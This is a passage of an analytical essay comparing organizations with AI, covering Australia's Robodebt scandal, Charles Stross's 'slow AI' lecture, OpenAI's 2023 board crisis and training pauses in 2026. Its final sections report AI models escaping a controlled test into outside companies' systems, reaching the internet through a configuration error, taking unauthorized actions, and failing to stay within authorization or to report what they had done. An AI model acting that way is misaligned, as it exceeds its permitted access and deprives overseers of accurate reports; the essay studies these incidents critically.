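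Some of what followed fits Winner's account of lost control. The departments shared information badly, and a minister and a department head depended on specialists, as the Kaiser had. Marise Payne, then the minister for human services, relied on the written promise that nothing would change, and the Commission thought she was entitled to. Renée Leon, who took over as head of Human Services in September 2017, asked her chief lawyer more than once whether the scheme was lawful, and the lawyer assured her that it was.

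But they were ignorant largely because other people had kept information from them. The Commission concluded that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had deliberately set out to mislead cabinet, and that Leon's chief lawyer had no reasonable basis for her confidence. It also described what happened to several clear warnings:

- In January 2017 the acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice on averaging. The Commission found that Kathryn Campbell, the department's permanent head, told staff to stop working on the answer.
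- The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, asked Social Services for its legal advice the next month. Serena Wilson, a deputy head of the department, withheld the 2014 advice. The department later sent it together with new advice that contradicted it, and falsely claimed that Human Services had changed the plan to deal with its concerns.
- Consultants from PricewaterhouseCoopers had almost finished a critical report on the scheme when, the Commission found, Campbell decided that they should not deliver it.
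- In March 2017 a tribunal ruled that averaging was unlawful because it was not enough evidence of a debt. Human Services did not appeal, and went on averaging.
- In August 2018 an outside law firm sent Social Services draft advice that the practice was unlawful. The department never asked for a final version.

This evidence favours disguised choice. Officials who did not know whether the scheme was lawful could have asked an independent lawyer at any time, and several made an effort to avoid doing so. The scheme was also easy to understand. It divided a person's annual income by 26, and that average is plainly a poor guide to what the person earned in a particular fortnight.

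The complicated organization still mattered, because two departments and frequent changes of minister made it easier to keep a document from someone who might have acted on it. Officials were also under heavy pressure to deliver the savings the government had promised. By 2017 they were taking more care to protect the scheme than to ensure accurate payments, which is close to reverse adaptation. By July 2017, Tudge knew that families had named the scheme as a factor in at least two suicides, but he did not order a full review.

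Commissioner Catherine Holmes blamed "venality, incompetence and cowardice", according to UTS (2023). Incompetence can explain the honest mistakes some people made, but not why others withheld the 2014 advice.

### Who paid for it

The Commission referred six people to Australia's new anti-corruption body, which decided in 2024 not to investigate. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals* reported that the body thought it was unlikely to find significant new evidence. The body reversed its decision after its inspector criticized how its head had handled a conflict of interest.

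In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled officials at Social Services in 2015, and Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by Morrison, Campbell or the other two. It did not refer anyone for prosecution, because a court could not hear key admissions made during the investigation and the remaining evidence was too weak.

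The 2026 findings make the case for disguised choice less certain for those at the top. The Royal Commission said that Morrison allowed cabinet to be misled because he failed to ask an obvious question. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* says the later inquiry blamed the departments for his failure to notice that their advice was misleading. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, claims that the later inquiry rejected the main findings against him. The two inquiries applied different tests, since a person can fail badly in public office without being corrupt. But both found that Withnell and Wilson deliberately misled others, so the evidence of disguised choice is strongest for these two.

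Winner was closer to the truth about punishment. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials, including Campbell and Leon, had broken the service's code of conduct 97 times between them. Some had already left the service and could not be dismissed. An inquiry with hundreds of thousands of documents was able to establish who had done what, but it led to no criminal charges.

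### What stopped the scheme

Some of the first objections came from staff. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at Human Services, warned her supervisors in early 2016 that the process could not find the information needed to check a debt, and in January 2017 she wrote to Campbell. Neither warning changed the scheme. If an employee refused to work on a case, the department could give it to somebody else, and with the online system it needed fewer employees to cooperate. In 2018 it also began using agency workers, who were easier to replace. Taylor's messages did survive as evidence for the Commission, but an agency that replaced its clerks with AI agents might not have such a record.

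Journalists and the people who spoke to them achieved more. After a wave of critical stories in the summer of 2016–17, the department suspended averaging for some cases for about six months. But people who depend on an agency for their income take a serious risk when they criticize it in public. Tudge's office responded to the criticism by giving the media personal information about people who had complained. According to an extract from the Commission's report on the blog North Coast Voices, a media professional named Miller testified that fewer people spoke out afterwards, "which was the intention".

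Tribunal members were independent enough to reject averaging repeatedly. But each decision helped only the person who had appealed, and the tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, so other people with the same problem could not easily learn of them. Human Services also avoided a ruling from a higher court by not appealing.

The scheme ended only after legal action. In early 2019 Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, sued in the Federal Court on behalf of Madeleine Masterton. The department then recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court little to decide. Legal Aid brought a second case for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund of about $1,700 the department had taken. While her case was pending, the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaging alone could not prove a debt. In November 2019 the government stopped relying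 on averaging alone, and the court declared, with the government's consent, that Amato's debt was not valid.

This depended mostly on people outside the departments. Amato had to dispute the debt, lawyers had to represent her for free, and the judge had to be someone ministers could not dismiss. The Solicitor-General was inside the government and gave it an answer it did not want, but nobody asked him during the scheme's first three years, and the lawsuits made the question hard to avoid.

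In 2020 the government cancelled the debts it raised through averaging, and Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised (APRA 2024). The government also settled a class action, in a deal that The New Daily's *‘Gross betrayal’* (2023) valued at $1.2 billion. Most of this was refunds and cancelled debts, and only $112 million was compensation. Evidence from the Royal Commission later led the claimants' lawyers to challenge the settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million.

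The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government publish the rules behind automated decisions, give people a clear way to challenge them, and consider setting up a body to audit them. It also said managers should consult frontline staff and respond to their feedback.

Australia has been slow to act on the first of these ideas. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese news report, covers a warning from the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research group, that the government could repeat Robodebt. One of the group's examples is a program that decides how much home care older people receive. It often underestimates what they need, and assessors are not allowed to correct the result. In September 2026 Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, introduced a bill that would require agencies to tell people when an automated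 system has made a decision about them, explain the decision and let them ask for a review. Those rights would help older people object, but assessors would also need permission to correct the mistakes they see.

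## Charles Stross's 2017 lecture and the company as slow AI

The inquiries into Robodebt traced an apparently automatic process back to people's choices. In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a lecture to a congress of hackers and activists in Leipzig, Charles Stross instead treated the company as an agent in its own right. He answered "Almost literally" when an audience member asked whether he thought companies were literally AIs.

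Stross defended this with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room and answers written Chinese questions by following a rulebook, so people outside think someone inside understands Chinese. Searle argued from this that a computer following rules understands nothing. Stross argued that it makes little difference to people outside whether software or employees apply the rules, and that a company is therefore an AI built out of human beings.

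But employees usually understand what they are doing. Colleen Taylor, the compliance officer who warned her managers about Robodebt, could see that the rules were producing wrong answers, unlike the person in Searle's room. Her department ignored her, so it looked much like the room from outside.

### The argument of the lecture

Stross dated the invention of these AIs to between 1553 and 1844. In 1844, a British law let people register a company for a fee instead of seeking a royal charter or an act of Parliament. He quoted the eighteenth-century lawyer Stewart Kyd's definition of a corporation, which he thought sounded like a piece of software: many individuals united in one body that never dies and can act in several respects as an individual.

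Stross said a company can replace its employees much as a body replaces its cells. It can also dismiss a chief executive who damages it, as Harvey Weinstein's film company had done two months before the lecture. Each company has an overt goal, such as brewing beer, but Stross said they all share the hidden goal of bringing in revenue. He compared this to Bostrom's paperclip machine. He called Tesla a battery maximizer and SpaceX a maximizer of cargo in orbit, and he found it odd that Elon Musk worried about dangerous AI without noticing that his own companies resembled it.

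Stross was not careful about defining the hidden goal. He said at different points that companies maximize revenue, that Musk's companies maximize returns to shareholders, and that a company must make money or a bigger one will take it over. As Baumol's example showed, maximizing revenue and maximizing profit can lead to different decisions, and a company that only needs enough money to survive isn't maximizing anything. SpaceX is a particularly poor example, because Musk held most of the votes and had said for years that he founded it to settle Mars.

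Stross also said that a typical company in the S&P 500 lasted 60 years in the 1950s and now lasts less than 20, mostly because companies buy one another. Figures like these usually measure how long a company stays in the index, and a company can leave the index without closing. Even so, they fit poorly with his comparison, because companies should be lasting longer if they protect themselves as well as a paperclip machine would.

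Stross's most detailed example was the car. Drivers need fuel, roads and insurance, so carmakers have reason to lobby for laws and town plans that suit them. Stross admitted that carmakers alone are not a pure paperclip maximizer, so he added oil companies, road builders and insurers. He attributed about 1.25 million road deaths a year to these industries' push to sell cars. But a group of industries has no board or budget, and nobody sets its targets. Winner's idea of technological drift describes road deaths better, because it does not require anyone to have intended them.

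Stross described two ways that government regulation of companies goes wrong. One is regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator. His example was Ajit Pai, a former lawyer for the telephone company Verizon who ran the Federal Communications Commission when it repealed its net neutrality rules. The other is regulatory lag, in which regulation arrives too late. European rules on cookies, the small files that websites use to recognize visitors, took effect in 2011, when companies already had other ways to track people. The European Court of Justice ruled that Uber was a taxi service eight years after the company's founding, and Stross pointed out that taxi drivers could go hungry in that time.

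Pai's party also opposed net neutrality, so his old job may not explain his vote. Regulation has had large successes too, as Stross acknowledged. American road deaths per mile driven fell by about four fifths between 1966 and 2019, partly because governments required safer cars. Governments also banned leaded petrol, but slowly. It went on sale in 1923, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped only in 2021.

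Stross concluded that the law, which is often too slow for companies, would do even worse against software. He warned of targeted propaganda, fake video, deliberately addictive apps, and apps that direct mobs to their victims. By 2027, he said, nobody would be able to trust a video without a cryptographic signature linking it to a camera. This was a good forecast, since video generators had made convincing fakes cheap to make by 2025. But he extrapolated it from the software of 2017, which he could have done without comparing companies to AI.

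### The alien invasion of 2010

In his December 2010 blog post *Invaders from Mars*, Stross wrote that companies have three goals: growth, profitability and the avoidance of pain, by which he meant lawsuits, prosecution and a falling share price. Futurismic's *Aliens among us* (2010) quotes his conclusion that people live "in the aftermath of an alien invasion" by non-human entities with non-human goals.

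This list is closer to Galbraith's account than the lecture's single goal is. It separates growth from profit, and avoiding pain resembles the managers' wish to keep outsiders from interfering. But Galbraith explained each goal by what the staff gained from it, while Stross assigned all three to the company itself.

The economist Paul Krugman disagreed with Stross. He blamed the financial crisis on greedy individuals who used companies such as Lehman Brothers to enrich themselves, often destroying the companies in the process. Pay records give this view some support. Lucian Bebchuk and two colleagues calculated that Lehman's five top executives received about $1 billion from bonuses and share sales between 2000 and the bank's collapse in 2008. But the executives also lost heavily on the shares they had kept, so they probably did not expect the bank to fail.

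One of Futurismic's readers combined the two views, arguing that a company's structure makes most employees go along with what it does, and that this protects the few who exploit it. This explains why a company can do things most of its staff dislike, even if it has no mind of its own.

### Where the comparison came from

Stross did not mention Mumford, Ellul, Galbraith or Winner in the lecture. Others had compared organizations with thinking machines long before him. One was Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he called bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations "machines of flesh and blood". He argued that when an organization uses people as cogs, it hardly matters that they are alive.

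Wiener warned that neither kind of machine gives the right answers to people who ask the wrong questions. He liked W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation from their son's employer after a machine kills their son. The danger, as in the paperclip example, is that the wish is granted exactly as stated. Wiener's link to Mumford is documented, since Mumford discussed his work in 1970, but Stross's lecture only resembles Wiener's ideas.

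Herbert Simon is a firmer link, because he studied organizations and then helped to found AI. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947) he argued that nobody can compare every possible option. He said an organization helps by dividing up decisions and giving each person a few facts and goals, and people then settle for an option that is good enough. In 1956 Simon, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw produced the Logic Theorist, often called the first AI program, which used rules of thumb to look for mathematical proofs because it could not try every possibility. Before the program ran on a computer, Simon gave cards with its instructions to his wife, his children and some students, who spent an evening carrying out its steps themselves.

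The historian Jonnie Penn argued in *The Economist* in 2018 that AI "thinks like a corporation" because Simon applied his ideas about how organizations make decisions to minds and machines. If so, early AI resembles companies partly because it drew on ideas about how they work. Penn's argument applies less well to today's systems, which use neural networks and grew largely out of research on models of nerve cells.

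Galbraith and the AI researchers also used Simon's work differently. Galbraith used March and Simon's work to explain why employees adopt a company's goals. The Logic Theorist's programmers gave it its goal, so they didn't have to explain why it would adopt one.

The American science-fiction writer Ted Chiang published an essay on AI and capitalism in BuzzFeed the same month as Stross's lecture. Boing Boing's *LLCs are slow AIs* (2017) grouped the two writers together, but their agreement does not show that either borrowed from the other. Chiang referred to the Marxist critic Fredric Jameson, who popularized the saying that it is easier to imagine the end of the world than the end of capitalism.

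In *The Handover* (2023), the British political theorist David Runciman went back much further, to Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 described the state as an artificial man. Runciman treats states and companies as artificial agents that outlive their members, and asks how they will deal with AI. Including states improves on Stross's account, because states can tax, imprison and conscript people, and they make the laws under which companies exist.

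Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, accept that AI resembles markets and bureaucracies but deny that any of them is an agent. With Alison Gopnik and James Evans, they argued in *Science* in 2025 that large AI models are "cultural and social technologies", which organize information people have produced. On this view, markets and bureaucracies reduce a complicated world to summaries such as prices and statistics, and AI models do something similar with text.

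Every summary omits something, and the omission can help one group at another's expense even if the system that produces the summary has no goals of its own. The historian William Cronon described how nineteenth-century Chicago sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers did not have to inspect it. Grain elevator owners then mixed good grain with poor until it just met the standard for a higher grade. Farmers knew they were losing money but found it hard to explain how.

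Farrell and Shalizi's 2026 work on bureaucracy builds on Simon and cites Dan Davies and fiction by Stross and Chiang, but it cites none of the four older writers. Heystee is unusual in going back to these writers directly, using Ellul to criticize Bostrom.

### Reassurance and alarm

Some writers use the comparison to argue that people should worry less about future AI. Chiang started from Musk's example of an AI told to pick strawberries that covers the world with strawberry fields. He thought technology companies already behaved this way, and that their leaders had imagined "a devil in their own image", a phrase Boucher quotes. Kottke, in *Ted Chiang on the similarities between civilization-destroying AIs and Silicon Valley*, concluded that we should worry less about superintelligent machines than about the machines we have already built, which lack remorse and insight.

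The mathematician Haggstrom (2018) called this a non sequitur. Companies exist and superintelligent AI does not, but that doesn't mean only companies are dangerous. Chiang's explanation of why technology leaders are afraid doesn't settle the matter either, because people can fear a real danger for bad reasons. Wiener, who did not run a technology company, had similar worries in 1950.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, thought Chiang's observation was sound but too narrow. In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), he pointed out that evolution relentlessly favours reproduction and politics favours electability, just as capitalism favours money. If so many processes count as optimizers, calling a company an optimizer tells us little about how it will behave.

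Another reassuring argument is that people have lived with powerful organizations for centuries. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* argues that organizations already have preferences and great power to satisfy them. In *The singularity already happened*, Wei quotes a blog post that says profit-seeking firms have added a lot of value to the world, although they have done serious harm in many cases. But this experience is reassuring about AI only if AI has the same limits as companies.

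Stross used the comparison first to make fun of Musk's fears, and then to argue that governments that had failed to control slow AIs would find fast ones harder to control. The economist DeLong (2025), in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, also uses the term "slow-AIs", and thinks their scale and impersonal rules make them powerful and unaccountable. He includes government bureaucracies among them, and one of his examples is the body counts of the Vietnam War.

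The alarming argument is sounder because it requires that the reasons companies are hard to govern also apply to AI, not that the two be equally dangerous. One of those reasons, acting faster than the law, clearly applies. Political influence depends more on who owns the AI, since legislators protect companies partly because they employ voters and pay for campaigns. An AI owned by a large company would have both advantages, while one with no owner would start with neither.

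### Are companies cleverer than their employees?

The main objection is that companies are not superintelligent. In a 2015 blog post, Alexander wrote that no number of eight-year-olds, however well organized, could beat a chess grandmaster. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on Arbital, a reference site that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to found, develops the argument. If Microsoft had entered a Go tournament in 2010, it could have picked its best player, but its other employees would not have helped that player much. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, won a game against more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves.

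According to Arbital, a company has no general advantage in speed, because a thousand people cannot think a thought a thousand times faster than one. It also cannot redesign its employees' brains or make perfect copies of its best people, and its executives may refuse to serve its interests if doing so could send them to prison. A paperclip machine could have all the advantages companies lack, without the same internal resistance. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* adds that if companies were perfect at pursuing their goals, anyone could get the best nuclear plant a human could imagine by writing a good enough contract.

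Arbital accepts that companies are superhuman at work they can divide into many parts. Boeing, for example, can design a far better airliner than any single engineer could. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* therefore places companies closest to what Bostrom called collective superintelligence, though he reserved the term for something much more powerful than any existing group. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* reports preliminary evidence that groups often outperform individuals of similar average intelligence. That evidence is compatible with the objection, because the objection compares the group with its best member.

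The Kasparov game is evidence for both sides. The crowd held out for 62 moves, which few of the voters could have done alone, but it relied heavily on suggestions from a handful of strong players. *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* makes the same point about business strategy, arguing that when a company outsmarts its rivals, it is usually because of a few unusually clever people at the top.

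However, a company can be hard to control without being cleverer than everyone else. Tobacco companies were no better at science than the researchers who linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, but they had money, lawyers and a reason to keep arguing. The US Food and Drug Administration did not gain authority over cigarettes until 2009. The objection defeats the claim that companies are superintelligent, but Stross's warning about regulators does not depend on that claim.

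Software can also make companies faster. In August 2012 faulty trading software at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, sent millions of unintended orders and lost the company about $440 million in 45 minutes. Its staff could not work out what was wrong in time. Software also makes copying easier. A restaurant chain can't copy its best manager, but it could run the same AI manager in every branch and replace all the copies at once.

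Stross expected companies to automate quickly, so he could reply that the objection applies mainly to past companies. But his evidence comes from those companies. As a company becomes more like an AI, the history of companies made of people becomes a less reliable guide to what it will do.

### How a company gets its goals

Stross described companies as having a goal but said little about where it came from, a question on which the older writers had spent much of their effort. In Mumford's account the king set the goal, while in Galbraith's it came from the specialists' hopes for promotion and their loyalty to the company. Winner described how managers keep an organization running by changing its purpose.

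Stross did suggest one mechanism, the disappearance of companies without revenue. This is the selection by competition that Dafoe used to repair Ellul's theory. It explains why surviving companies earn enough to continue, but not what they do with the remaining money. Near the end of his argument, Stross conceded that companies have several goals, including those of whoever is "in the driving seat". This reintroduces Krugman's greedy individuals and leaves open when they, rather than the company, determine what it does.

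*The UFAI among us*, an online discussion, includes a useful test of whether a company has its own goals. If Apple made a lot of money and none of the people who influence its decisions received any, that would be evidence that Apple had acquired the goal of making money independently of them. But executives own shares, so the pursuit of profit is weak evidence of a non-human goal. The discussion also points to the "Iron Law of Bureaucracy", the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle's rule that people devoted to an organization itself end up running it, rather than those devoted to its purpose. Unlike Stross's idea of a hidden goal, this rule explains how an organization's purpose can change from within.

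Kodak shows why the interests of the people inside a company matter. One of its engineers, Steven Sasson, built a digital camera in 1975, but managers were slow to develop a product that threatened their profitable film business. A machine designed only to maximize long-term revenue would have had no stake in film itself, whereas Galbraith's specialists would have, because their jobs and standing depended on it. The example is imperfect, because by 2005 Kodak was selling more digital cameras than any other company in the United States, and it went bankrupt in 2012 partly because people had started taking photographs with their phones.

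Organizations also have goals that nobody can measure on one scale. Simon and two colleagues described the Work Projects Administration, an American agency of the 1930s that aimed both to help unemployed people at once and to spend in ways that would revive the economy. Officials at several levels had to keep deciding how much of one goal to give up for the other. The paperclip machine has only one goal, so it never has to make such trade-offs.

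Other people influence a company's goals too. One reader of Stross's lecture objected on the discussion site MetaFilter that companies adapt to the society around them, while a paperclip maximizer has a fixed aim and ignores feedback. Customers can stop buying and governments can change the law, so a company that ignored them completely would probably fail.

In *Ascended Economy?*, on Slate Star Codex, Alexander imagined how that feedback might end. One company uses steel to make mining robots, and another uses the robots to produce steel. They could go on trading and expanding even if no human wanted either product. Alexander did not know whether a whole economy could work this way, and he noted that the first companies must have sold things to people. Somebody would also have to own the two companies, lend them money and let them keep their land. Galbraith and Winner would have asked what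 those people gained by letting the trade continue, and whether they could still bear the losses from stopping it.

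## OpenAI from the 2023 board dispute to the training pauses of 2026

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began with a board that answered to no shareholders and could in principle close the company. In November 2023 the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Less than five days later he had won his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him had agreed to leave. The dismissal tests Galbraith's claim that specialists defeat the authority nominally above them. In 2026 the company's managers stopped work on their most advanced AI models several times, which tests Ellul's claim that people cannot refuse an effective technique.

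### What the board could do

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop very capable AI for the benefit of humanity. By 2019 it needed more computing power than donors would pay for, so it set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would receive anything beyond that. In its legal documents, the subsidiary warned investors that it might never make a profit and advised them to think of their money as something like a donation.

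The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary and chose their own successors. In its announcement of Altman's dismissal, OpenAI (2023) called the nonprofit "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities". Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the company but had no seat on the board and no vote on its members.

Three directors had left earlier in 2023 and nobody had replaced them, so the board had six members and four votes were enough to remove the chief executive. The six were Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

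### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman in a video call. They gave Microsoft only a few minutes' notice. O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press that the board said a review had found Altman "not consistently candid" with it. The board did not say what he had concealed. It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. It expected Brockman to stay as president, but Fortune (2023) reported that he resigned within hours. Three senior researchers also resigned that night.

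By Saturday investors were pressing for Altman's return. The chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff in a memo that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board, not from malfeasance or anything to do with finances or safety. The memo left employees with even less reason to think the board had been right.

Altman returned to the office on Sunday with a visitor's badge to negotiate, but the talks failed. Murati had taken his side, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Just before midnight in California, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

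On Monday employees published a letter saying that they might resign and join this group unless the directors brought back Altman and Brockman and then resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had a job for everyone at OpenAI. About 500 of the roughly 770 employees had signed by the morning, and more than 700 by the end of the day. Sutskever also signed and said he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. The board had meanwhile asked Dario Amodei, the head of its rival Anthropic, to take over as chief executive and merge the two companies, but he declined.

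According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, even Shear, the board's new chief executive, threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman. Late on Tuesday 21 November, the two sides agreed that Altman would return under a new board of former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor, former Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers and D'Angelo. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first, and Altman accepted an investigation into what had happened.

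### Why the board lost

The dispute partly fits Galbraith's account of the technostructure. OpenAI's value lay in what groups of specialists knew how to do together, and the directors could not replace 700 of them. But Galbraith described executives quietly approving what committees had already decided, because the executives could not check the work. OpenAI's directors overruled the organization, and its specialists responded with something closer to a strike.

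The specialists were not united at the start, either. In October 2025, Sutskever testified in Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct, and that much of the evidence came from Murati. The specialists also fought to keep Altman, although on Galbraith's theory a company run by committees should be little affected by the loss of its chief executive.

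Investors are the obvious alternative explanation. Some considered suing the directors, but they had a weak case because the directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission. Microsoft had leverage without suing because it supplied OpenAI's computers, had a licence to most of its technology, and could pay its whole staff. Nadella said in an interview that week that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". Without his offer to hire them, employees who resigned would have had to find separate jobs or raise money for a new company, so their threat to leave would have been much less believable.

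Employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Press reports put the sale at around $1 billion, or about $1.3 million for each of the 770 employees if they had all sold equal amounts. The sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed.

Some people risked more than money. In a post that Search Engine Journal reproduced, one employee, Reiichiro Nakano, wrote that he had signed while he was on a work visa, his application for permanent residence was in progress and his family was about to move to the United States. He did not know what would happen next but was confident that "we will be taken care of". His signing is good evidence of loyalty, though Microsoft had also promised him a job.

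Employees probably felt less strongly than the number of signatures suggests. An employee might have held $2 million in shares and seen that 500 colleagues had signed. If those colleagues left, the shares would be worth almost nothing whether or not the employee signed. If the letter succeeded, Altman would be back in charge and might learn who had refused. Signing also didn't commit anyone to resign, because the letter said only that employees "may" do so. Toner later said that staff had been afraid to go against Altman and believed they had to choose between his return and the company's destruction. She had an interest in explaining the letter this way, but the incentives she described were real.

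The directors made things worse by having no successor who would stay loyal to them for more than two days and by keeping their evidence from employees, investors and even the person they hired to run the company. Toner's explanation was that Altman would have undermined them if he had learned of the plan. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their authority but had rushed, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer their concerns. OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's report.

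These explanations depend on one another. Microsoft's offer would have mattered little if the staff had been unwilling to leave, and the staff could threaten to leave together because Microsoft would hire them all. When Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research, left with several colleagues around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic, their departure did not change who ran OpenAI. In 2023, by contrast, specialists could defeat the board because nearly all of them acted at once, a rich company was ready to hire them, and the board had given them no reason to hesitate.

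The staff letter also complained that directors had told the company's leaders that destroying OpenAI could be consistent with its mission. The directors may have been legally right. But although they could have closed the company, they could not have stopped its work, because most of its employees would have continued it at Microsoft, using much of the same technology.

### Control after the 2025 restructuring

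In December 2024, OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control of its business. Investors had pressed for a simpler structure, and under a March 2025 deal, a planned $40 billion investment could fall to $20 billion if the company did not restructure by the end of the year. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, had the authority to object. In May 2025, after talks with them, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control.

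The restructuring took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the business, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the rest. The restructuring removed the limit on investors' returns, but the Foundation kept the right to appoint and dismiss the business's directors, and its safety committee could stop the release of a model. The attorneys general also required directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety questions.

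So investors got shares that could grow in value without limit, while the nonprofit kept most of the formal authority it had in 2023. It is less certain that the nonprofit could use that authority against the company's management. Almost all the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also joined the board of the business, and any future board would know that the last attempt to remove him had failed.

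OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the Foundation's safety committee may oversee decisions about whether a model is safe enough to go ahead. However, the company's managers announced the pauses of 2026 as their own decisions. Even if the committee agreed with them, the pauses do not show that it could impose one.

### What the companies stopped

In July 2026 OpenAI's models got out of a controlled test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then found early signs that Astra, an unreleased model, might be able to attack well-protected computer systems with little human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*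 (2026) suggested that OpenAI could be the first leading AI company to commit to slowing one of its own models because of such abilities.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. The pause covered the latest models OpenAI intended to release. Smaller training runs continued, and the largest planned run stayed on hold longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that this run restarted on 28 August.

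Anthropic had recently insisted that its safeguards were good enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But its models had also entered other organizations' systems during tests. At the end of August, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It had resumed most of this work by then, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

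OpenAI paused training again in September after a model in training gained limited internet access through a configuration error and reached an outside chatbot. Later that month it dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version of the model it had just launched. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done.

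| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks, in the summer |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Some riskier training and outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks, in the summer |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
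| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Never released; GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November |
| Anthropic | The first stage of training for its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

Unlike the others, Anthropic's delay of its next model was not caused by an incident. Amodei announced it on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. He said the purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

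### Delay or refusal

Ellul's claim is wrong if it means that the people who run a technical system cannot stop it. OpenAI and Anthropic had methods that worked and close rivals, but still set aside some of their most valuable work. OpenAI wrote that its new security rules had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It gave no overall figure, but estimated that monitoring its models took about 20 per cent as much computing power as running them.

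But Ellul allowed for delays, and both companies intended from the start to resume. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), when OpenAI first slowed its work on Astra, it said it would eventually release the model. The clearest case of refusal is GPT-6.1 Astra, but OpenAI had a successor on sale seven weeks later. These are much weaker examples of restraint than the American ban on supersonic flight over land, which lasted for decades.

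A follower of Ellul could also call the pauses maintenance, because safety is hard to separate from efficiency here. A business does not want software that exceeds its instructions and misdescribes its work, so OpenAI could have withdrawn GPT-6.1 Astra simply because it was a bad product. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and another break-in could have brought lawsuits and frightened investors.

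OpenAI's decision to block internet access during training is harder to reconcile with Ellul's theory. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company now trains its most advanced models without internet access and intends to continue until it has adequate safeguards. A model that will work on the internet could presumably learn useful things by practising there, so OpenAI is giving up a more effective method for a reason other than the model's performance. The restriction has lasted a few months so far. If it lasts for years while rivals train with internet access, it will be good evidence against Ellul.

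The companies' method of shortening the pauses fits Ellul's theory better. OpenAI used teams of AI agents to look for weaknesses in its defences, and it expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. This is similar to how governments responded to congestion by building more roads. It may still work, since people have often made a dangerous technology safer by adding more technology, but it makes the company more dependent on the systems it is trying to control.

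### How competition limits a pause

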